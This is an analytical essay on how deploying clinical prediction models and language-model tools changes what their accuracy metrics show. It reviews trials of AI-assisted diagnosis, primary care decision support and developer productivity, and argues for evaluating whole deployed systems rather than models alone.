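Acting on a prediction can make it less likely to come true (a self-defeating prediction) or more likely (a self-fulfilling one). Fybish and Susnjak illustrate both with hospital models. A warning that a patient will be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

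### When success looks like failure

The ward flags 150 of every 1,000 patients, and 80 of those would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents half of these deteriorations and nothing else changes, 40 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 80.

| Per 1,000 patients | In testing | After staff act on flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
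| Positive predictive value | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 66.7% |
| Specificity | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 87% |

The model flags the same patients as before, but every measure in the table has got worse. The apparent error rate has risen from 9% to 13%, enough for an ordinary drift detector such as DDM to raise an alarm after about 1,000 more patients. If the hospital responds by switching the model off, 40 more patients in every 1,000 will deteriorate.

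A trial at Duke University's cancer centre shows the same effect with real patients (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2020, *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*). The researchers used a model to predict which courses of radiotherapy would lead to an emergency visit or unplanned admission, then randomly assigned 311 high-risk courses to one check-up a week, as usual, or two. Emergency visits or admissions occurred in 22.3% of the courses with one weekly check-up and 12.3% of those with two, although the model's median predicted risk was about 19% in both groups. Someone who saw only the courses with two weekly check-ups could easily conclude that the model exaggerated risk.

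Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring the model's AUC only among patients who had the usual weekly check-ups, where it was 0.851.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used an existing hospital model and its patient records to simulate how much acting on predictions can distort measured accuracy. They relabelled some flagged patients as treated and some of their bad outcomes as prevented. As they made treatment more common and more effective, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the model's scores never changed. The AUC fell this low because treatment prevented bad outcomes in patients with high scores, so most of the remaining bad outcomes were in patients with low scores.

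A record of what staff did after each flag can help explain a fall in measured accuracy. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, suggest that if clinicians usually follow a model's recommendations, apparently poor performance could be a sign of success. If staff ignored most of the flags, treatment can't explain much of the fall. But even if staff treated most flagged patients, the treatment may not have worked, and the model may have got worse as well.

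### Correcting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues derive formulas that estimate how accurate the model would look if nobody had acted on it. The formulas use the model's causal effect, CE(M), which is the rate of the bad outcome with the model in use minus the rate without it. On the ward this is 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04. With D for deterioration, A for a flag and Ā for no flag, the corrected measures are

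$$\text{PPV} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{P(D \mid \bar{A})\,P(\bar{A})}{P(D) - CE(M)}$$

On the ward, the positive predictive value is 0.267 + 0.04 ÷ 0.15, or 53.3%. Sensitivity is 1 − 0.02 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04), or 80%. Both match the figures from testing.

CE(M) is hard to find because the hospital no longer sees what happens without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment. Suppose that before the hospital installed the model, staff gave the treatment to 50 of every 1,000 patients and prevented 10 deteriorations. They now give it to 200 and prevent 50. The model accounts for the 40 additional deteriorations prevented per 1,000 patients, so CE(M) is −0.04.

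Deteriorations that treatment prevented don't appear in any record, so a hospital has to estimate them by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. This assumes that the records contain everything that affected both who got treatment and who deteriorated, which the hospital can't test with its own data. If doctors are more likely to treat patients who look ill in ways they don't write down, treated patients will do worse than expected from their records, and the treatment will seem less effective than it is.

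If this makes the hospital underestimate the treatment's benefit by 10 percentage points per patient, the estimate of CE(M) shrinks from −0.04 to −0.025, and the corrected positive predictive value is 43.3% instead of 53.3%. The error depends on how many extra treatments the model has caused. If intensive care is always full, a model can change which patients go there but not how many. Ansari and colleagues show that the error then nearly disappears, provided the bias in the treatment estimate is the same before and after deployment.

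The formulas worked well in a simulation of a million patients, but the simulated clinicians ignored information that was not among the model's inputs. The simulation therefore couldn't show how the method performs when doctors act on such information, such as a patient's pallor.

The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its flags. If staff check unflagged patients less carefully, and 30 of them deteriorate instead of 20, the true causal effect is −0.03. Even with that figure, the formulas give a sensitivity of 70%, because they treat the ten extra patients as ones the model would have missed anyway. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while many ward models update their scores repeatedly.

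### When harm looks like success

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients whom the model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit.

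Some invented figures show what happens to the AUC. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| Policy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone (before the model) | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
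| Treat only slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |
| Treat only fast tumours | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |

When the centre treated everyone, 100 patients survived and 100 died, which makes 10,000 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 3,600 of these pairs correctly and ties on 4,800. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (3,600 + 2,400) ÷ 10,000, or 0.60. Under the new policy, 80 survive and 120 die. The model ranks 4,800 of the 9,600 pairs correctly and ties on 4,000, so the AUC is 0.71.

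Survival in the fast group has halved, yet the model seems to perform better because the two groups now differ more, which makes it easier to predict who will die. The best policy in the table is to treat only fast tumours, which spares the slow group the side effects without reducing survival. Under that policy, the model's AUC would be only 0.60.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. Suppose a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. Those patients no longer get ECMO and nearly all die, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the machines then improve enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out because it no longer uses ECMO on them.

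Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model used with a particular cut-off "self-fulfilling" if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. Some policies that are self-fulfilling by this definition help patients.

A model can provably be both self-fulfilling and harmful in a simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the one feature the model uses, such as slow or fast growth, each have two possible values. Doctors previously treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups defined by the feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival, giving it only to the group with better predicted survival will keep the AUC the same or raise it. The policy is harmful if it takes treatment away from patients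 who benefited. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was in testing.

Because only one group's treatment changes in this setting, the direction of the AUC shows whether the policy helped, provided one also knows the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad:

| Predicted outcome, and who gets treatment | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
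| Good, such as survival: treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good, such as survival: treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack: treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack: treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

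The ward fits the last row of the table if nobody had the treatment before. With the flag alone as the score, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.77, which correctly indicates a benefit. Few real wards are this simple, because doctors were usually treating some patients already and drift in the patient mix can also change the AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for reviewing a model that was already deployed without a proper evaluation.

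### Does calibration reveal the harm?

In the radiotherapy example, calibration reveals the problem better than the AUC does, because the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survived. On the ward, the model predicted that 53.3% of flagged patients would deteriorate and only 26.7% did. The model is miscalibrated in both cases, but the fast group did worse than predicted and the flagged ward patients did better.

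If a model was calibrated on past patients, its predictions estimate what would have happened under the old policy. The gap between predictions and outcomes then shows whether the new policy helped or harmed, as long as nothing else has changed. A milder winter, for example, would also make the ward's patients do better than predicted. The gap disappears if the cancer centre retrains its model on the new outcomes, because the model will then correctly predict 20% survival for patients who never get radiotherapy.

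Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, for every kind of patient either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the predicted outcome. So if a model stays well calibrated after launch, which a hospital might find reassuring, it hasn't changed the outcome it predicts.

The paper's conclusion that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions goes slightly too far. If the cancer centre treated only fast tumours, survival would stay at 60% and 40%, and the model would remain calibrated. But 100 patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that didn't improve their survival. The theorem shows only that the predicted outcome hasn't changed, and patients may care about other outcomes too.

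### Experiments that can tell the cases apart

After a hospital installs a model, its use changes patients' outcomes, but the patients and their care also change for other reasons. Comparing outcomes with last year's mixes these effects. A comparison with similar wards that don't use the model, over the same months, helps separate them because both groups share the same winter, new drugs and coding rules. Suppose the share of patients who deteriorate falls from 10% to 6% on wards with the model and from 10% to 7% on wards without it. The model then probably accounts for only one of the four percentage points.

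One way to get such a comparison is to hide the model's output for a random sample of patients, known as a hold-out set. Staff treat these patients as they would have without the model. The hidden flags show how accurate the model is under ordinary care, and comparing the two groups' outcomes shows whether using the model helps. If the ward hid the flags of one patient in ten, the positive predictive value would be near 53.3% in the hold-out set and 26.7% among the rest, and staff would know that treatment explained the gap.

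If a system flags 150 of 1,000 patients a month, hiding one flag in ten gives 15 hidden flags a month. Estimating the positive predictive value to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 hidden flags, which take more than six months to collect.

A hospital can also randomise which caregivers get the model at launch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this design, a cluster-randomised trial, the best experiment. Randomising whole wards prevents a nurse from learning from flagged patients which signs matter and then using that knowledge on control patients. But it takes many more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deteriorations from 10% to 6%, a trial that randomises individuals needs about 720 patients in each group. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial with 500 patients per ward might need around 4,300 patients, or nine wards, in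 each group (assuming a correlation of 0.01 between patients on the same ward).

SHIELD-RT was smaller because it randomised only the high-risk courses. If the ward likewise randomised only flagged patients, about 50 in each group would be enough to detect the fall from 53.3% to 26.7%. Such a trial can't show whether staff have begun to neglect unflagged patients, because it doesn't compare those patients' care with and without the model.

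*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, criticises randomised trials for typically taking a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date. For example, a new international definition of sepsis in 2016 changed what sepsis models were supposed to predict. The review argues that such a change during a trial would cause "catastrophic confounding". That seems overstated, because a new definition would affect both groups at once. The result would be harder to apply, but the comparison between the groups would still be fair.

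The concern about speed is stronger, though trials can be short. SHIELD-RT enrolled its patients in under six months with a model that stayed fixed throughout. The short enrollment period left the result imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 1.6 to 18.3 percentage points. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) reports that extracting the trial's data took a median of five hours of a physics resident's time each week, and running the model and assigning patients took another hour and a half. If a later version of a model flags mostly the same patients, a hospital may be able to reuse the results for those patients and collect new data only where the versions disagree.

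### Random predictions before deployment

*Actions Have Consequences* proposes a way to test whether predictions change outcomes without training a model. In Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), each case gets a prediction of 0 or 1 at random, and the researcher checks whether outcomes differ between the two groups. The predictions must be random because a real model gives different predictions to different kinds of people. For example, patients flagged by a real model would deteriorate more often than others even if nobody saw the flags.

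If α₀ and α₁ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups and m is the average of the two rates, the number of cases needed in each group is

$$N = \chi^2_\delta \, \frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

For a test at the 5% level, χ²_δ is 3.841. If 10% of patients deteriorate without a flag and a random flag lowers that to 5%, the formula gives about 213 patients per group. If the flag lowers the rate only to 9%, it gives about 6,600. The paper calls effects too small to detect with the number of cases available "regions of indistinguishability".

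These numbers are too low for planning a study. The formula gives the sample size at which an average result only just reaches significance, so about half of studies that size would miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study needs about twice as many cases, or about 430 per group in the first example.

The paper's only test on real, unaltered data used a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but there was no sign of an effect in the women's section. The effect was so small that samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. A position on a page isn't really a prediction, so the test shows that the statistical method works but provides little evidence about predictions.

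OPAB assumes that a prediction affects everyone in much the same way. If a flag led to a treatment that saved some patients and harmed as many others, the two groups would have the same average outcome and the test would detect no effect. The method also does not account for delays in learning the outcome or errors in recording it.

The test is better suited to a website than a hospital, because doctors who knew the flags were random would ignore them, and doctors who didn't know would treat healthy patients and reassure sick ones based on false information. Hiding a flag at least leaves the doctor's own judgment unaffected.

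### Is it acceptable to withhold a prediction?

The main objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor should use any information that could help the patient. On the example ward, hiding a flag raises a patient's risk of deteriorating by 26.7 percentage points, so hiding 96 flags would lead to about 26 deteriorations that treatment could have prevented. Ansari and colleagues make the same objection to withholding a tool's outputs once clinicians rely on it and its use is the standard of care.

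Researchers usually defend trials against such objections by appealing to equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which option is better. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue that this defence mostly fails for hold-out sets, because no uncertainty remains if using the scores has proved better for patients, and there is no reason to use them if it has proved no better.

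They still defend some hold-out sets, mainly as a way to update a model without training it on outcomes it has influenced. They argue that the alternatives also harm patients, because a model that is never updated becomes less accurate, and one updated on treated patients may underestimate the risk of the people who most need treatment. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) also defends the practice, arguing that many settings have no workable alternative, and finds it more acceptable where the disadvantage to each person is small. Patients in a hold-out set go without the score but can still have every treatment.

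The ethical case for a hold-out set, a group of patients whose scores are withheld, depends on what the model predicts. SPARRA estimates the risk that someone in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors consider its monthly scores alongside many other factors. Chislett and colleagues think a case can be made for a hold-out set here because withholding a score is unlikely to do immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for a condition that can kill quickly. They consider a hold-out set for this model a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because the patients are too vulnerable.

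Asking for consent is also a problem because volunteers differ from other patients, and a model updated on volunteers may be less accurate for everyone else. Randomising whole regions or hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but the quality of care then depends on where a patient lives. SHIELD-RT didn't require individual consent because the university's review board had approved it as a quality improvement study. Its control group received the usual care, and the patients assigned to extra check-ups learned why.

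The argument about equipoise is weakest at launch, as Chislett and colleagues partly concede. Balcarcel and colleagues note that few intensive care models have been shown to improve outcomes that matter to patients. A hospital that installs one usually doesn't know whether its alerts will help, and the 26 preventable deteriorations are a known harm only after someone has measured the benefit. The hospital can also rarely train every ward at once. If it chooses the order at random, in a stepped-wedge trial, it has a control group during the launch and every ward eventually gets the model. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial of this kind in Wales, which tested a model that predicts emergency admissions.

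## Do better generated outputs lead to better outcomes?

The trials with planted errors measured the harm from wrong advice, but a hospital choosing a language model also needs to know how much correct advice helps. Researchers can measure that at four points: the model's answer when it has all the facts, the answer users get when they ask their own questions, the work users produce, and the outcomes that follow.

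Suppose the hospital's doctors start asking a language model about patients who are hard to diagnose. Working alone, they would diagnose 70 of 100 such patients correctly. The model gets 90 right from complete records, but only 80 when the doctors ask the questions, because they leave out some findings. The doctors reject some of its answers and end up with 76 correct diagnoses, six more than before. Two of those six patients would have had the same treatment anyway and three would have recovered regardless, so only one patient in 100 has a better outcome, even though the model scored 20 points higher than the doctors when it had complete records.

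### Physicians with and without a language model

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning and diagnoses without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, scored 92%.

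That experiment took place in late 2023 and its model is long out of date, but later trials also found a gap between the model alone and the people using it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) tested two workflows using a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate on diagnostic reasoning. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) tested clinicians on complex kidney cases, counting an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among their top three.

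| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Nephrology trial | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The last column is the clinicians' gain divided by the model's lead over unaided clinicians. Everett's workflows closed much more of that gap than plain access to GPT-4 did, which suggests that the design of the tool matters. But the trials used different cases and participants, and Goh's confidence interval extends to nearly half the gap, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

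Clinicians with AI did not do better than the model alone in any of these trials. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, described in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but the combination beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. These results don't show that a hospital should leave diagnosis to the model, because in Goh's trial, clinicians had already examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts for the written cases, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

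### Where good answers get lost

Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial tested none of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Poor prompting is plausible, since 16 of the 25 physicians with GPT-4 had never used it, had used it only once, or used it less than once a month.

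Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by checking how often the right diagnosis appears in the conversations. If it seldom appears, the physicians left out facts or asked the wrong questions. If it appears often and the physicians still give another answer, they ignored or misread it. Few trials report this measurement, although Goh's team saved the conversations needed for it.

The nephrology trial offers some evidence here, because its clinicians saw fixed suggestions instead of conversing with the AI. If those suggestions were as good as the answers GPT-5 gave on its own, bad prompting can't explain the remaining 20-point gap, and the clinicians must have passed over many correct diagnoses. They rarely made the opposite mistake of abandoning their own correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's.

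The scoring in Goh's trial may exaggerate the model's lead over physicians in diagnosis. Physicians earned points for writing out the evidence for and against three diagnoses. A model can easily complete every part of such a form, while a physician with five more cases to do may leave parts blank.

The benefit also depends on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 physicians working on five cases about managing patient care. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about 119 seconds longer per case. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients would need about 40 more minutes. Whether the higher score justifies the extra time depends on what the doctor would otherwise do with that time, which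 the score doesn't measure.

### Better records, but not clearly healthier patients

Measuring what happens to patients requires real consultations rather than written cases. Two studies tested the same kind of tool in consultations at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, provide most of the care there. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the record as the officer writes it. It shows a green light if it detects no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and a red light that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

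In an earlier version, officers had to ask for advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct feedback, so Penda made the new version run automatically.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with it (about 55 fewer per 1,000 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 72 fewer per 1,000). Grading by GPT-4.1 instead showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, so a study that relied on a model as judge would have reported a larger benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for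 OpenAI, which makes the model.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial with patient outcomes as its main measure (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

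Officers with the tool kept better records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, their odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't show that patients did better.

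The tool may still have helped. The trial's estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, using their allowance for similar results among patients of the same officer. Simulations suggested that a trial of effects on deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000.

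The small effect on patients is less surprising given that about 98% of the control group avoided treatment failure without the tool. If most people with a fever or a cough get better after a mediocre consultation, a better one can't change their outcome much. Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. The software made it easy to copy the model's suggestions into the notes, and the experts rated the visits without seeing the patients, so good notes served as a proxy label for good care. The trial found no significant change in correct antibiotic use, diagnosis of high blood pressure or patient satisfaction.

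Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 of the 1,000 completely and 573 in part, and disregarded 232. The experts judged that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

One benefit was lower spending on antibiotics, by about $0.15 per patient in the AI group, while the model cost $0.04 per patient. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and running the software.

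### A chatbot that asks the questions

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in two Chinese hospitals that had clearer benefits. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and history, and the specialist read its report before seeing them. Among the 2,069 patients, consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 11 seconds more reading the longer report, so they saved about 65 seconds per patient. Patients also rated communication with the doctor as easier, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

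The better output probably led to a better outcome because there were few steps between them where the gain could be lost. The chatbot asked the questions, so patients didn't have to know which facts mattered, and the specialist still made the diagnosis. Having the history already written down saves the doctor time almost directly. However, the main measures were time and experience, and a shorter consultation is only an improvement if it doesn't leave out something the patient needed.

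Specialists in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside it. This evidence is weaker because the specialists in that comparison weren't randomly assigned. Specialists in the trial also rated the chatbot's reports far more useful than the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex.

In other settings too, language models seem suited to preparing information for someone else to judge. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also describes a randomised study of screening cancer patients for clinical trials, in which people working with AI matched the accuracy of manual record review in substantially less time.

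### Do developers finish sooner?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result in software, though it is already out of date. It describes a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

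The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where the model had least to add and had no access to the unwritten knowledge they had built up. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might well help with small new projects or unfamiliar code.

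From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the estimates moved towards a speed-up. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the experiment tended to leave out the people and tasks with most to gain from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

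Asking developers directly avoids that problem but relies on their own estimates of the gain. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people take on tasks that AI makes easy. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. Even the value estimates may be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, around the time that METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered mostly different people doing different work, but the developers in the trial had been just as sure that AI was helping.

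*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that compared two models rather than AI with no AI. People had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The better model led to better work on this task, which had a single goal that a computer could measure, so nobody had to spend time deciding whether the result was good.

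Most work passes from one person to another. Suppose a new feature takes four days: two for writing the code, one for review, and one for testing and release. If AI makes writing the code four times as fast, the feature takes two and a half days, so the team is 1.6 times as fast as before. But if review then takes two days instead of one, because there is more code and nobody knows it well, the feature takes three and a half days and the team is only 1.14 times as fast as before.

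Data from working teams fit this pattern. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, the analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. The figures are observational, so other changes in the teams could explain part of the rise.

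The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents more than double an individual researcher's productivity. That is a large gain, but a much weaker claim than an eightfold increase.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors found most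 informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. The improvement is also mainly on tasks with clear answers, so the estimated speed-up is itself a measure of outputs.

### Measuring use as well as models

Several researchers conclude that evaluators should study people using a system, because scores for the model alone leave too much out. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes doing this through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME). FRAME would measure "user entropy", the paper's term for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work. Ordinary benchmarks remove this variety as noise.

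Schwartz and Waters distinguish three layers of evidence. Benchmarks give abstract knowledge of what a model can do. Pilots, audits and incident reports give contextual knowledge about one setting. Systematic knowledge comes from following many settings over time, and a manager could use it to learn whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework. Schwartz and Waters compare the first layer to a clinical trial and the third to epidemiology, which tracks treatments and diseases across whole populations.

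FRAME has two planned components. In a "testing sandbox", large panels of remote participants would carry out realistic tasks with commercial systems and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. This should capture the answers users get and the work they produce. It may not capture outcomes, because a stand-in task done at home involves no patient whose health could improve or colleague who must review the work.

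Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a related argument about alignment, which is roughly whether a system behaves as people intend. They write a deployed system's behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where M is the model, S is everything built around it, such as prompts, memory and tools, and C is the context, including its users and the people who oversee it. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. The two systems behave differently although M is identical, so no test of M alone can distinguish them.

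One paper proposes that anyone making a claim about alignment should state whether the evidence concerns the model, its responses, its interactions with users, or its deployment. The paper also examined 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user check it. In a separate test with 180 conversations, instructing models to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. An evaluator therefore can't test the model and the instruction separately and add up the results.

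The formula shows that a model's score alone can't establish how a deployed system will behave, though the score may still be informative. If S and C stay the same, a better M may well give better results, as it did in METR's pilot with two models. How well benchmark scores predict performance in deployment varies and has to be tested empirically. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its own index of benchmarks.

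Benchmarks are still worth running first because they are easy to repeat and test every model on the same questions. Randomised trials are expensive, and METR expects them to become more so as working without AI takes the control group more and more extra effort. A hospital with eight candidate models could run all of them on 500 old records within days and drop the worst five. Doctors could then question the other three about the same patients, which would show how much each model's performance drops when users choose which facts to give it. Only the best model would go into a randomised trial. The hospital should set the first cut-off low, because a model that is worse than its doctors overall can still help if it detects the cases they miss.

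By the time a trial's results are published, the hospital may be using a newer model. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and describe their result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Their findings about the clinics may still apply after the model is replaced. Experts judged more than nine in ten of the red alerts safe and appropriate, so a stronger model could have improved little on that measure, and officers could have ignored its advice just as easily.

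## How do the three failures make one another worse?

Staff on a ward can notice a failing model as long as they keep checking it, their records show what really happened to patients, and someone compares the model's output with those records. Automation bias weakens the checking and can distort the records. Drift then goes unnoticed, and a hospital that retrains the model on distorted records builds the old errors into the new version.

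### Trust that outlasts accuracy

Suppose the new strain reaches the ward after the model has worked well for a year. The model now misses twice as many patients, but the nurses have no obvious reason to trust it less.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that trust would stay high. Participants relied heavily on language models from the first conversations, and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, people trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record increased trust in the models more than trust in the humans. The sessions were short and used puzzles, so they can't show how quickly a nurse's trust would fade over months.

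Trust can also reduce the evidence that would reveal drift. A hospital can estimate how many flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment by looking at those whom staff left untreated. If the ward flags 150 patients a month and staff treat 60% of them, 60 remain untreated, and it takes less than two months to accumulate the 96 patients needed for a reasonable estimate of the positive predictive value. If staff come to trust the model and treat 98%, only three remain untreated each month, and the same estimate takes 32 months.

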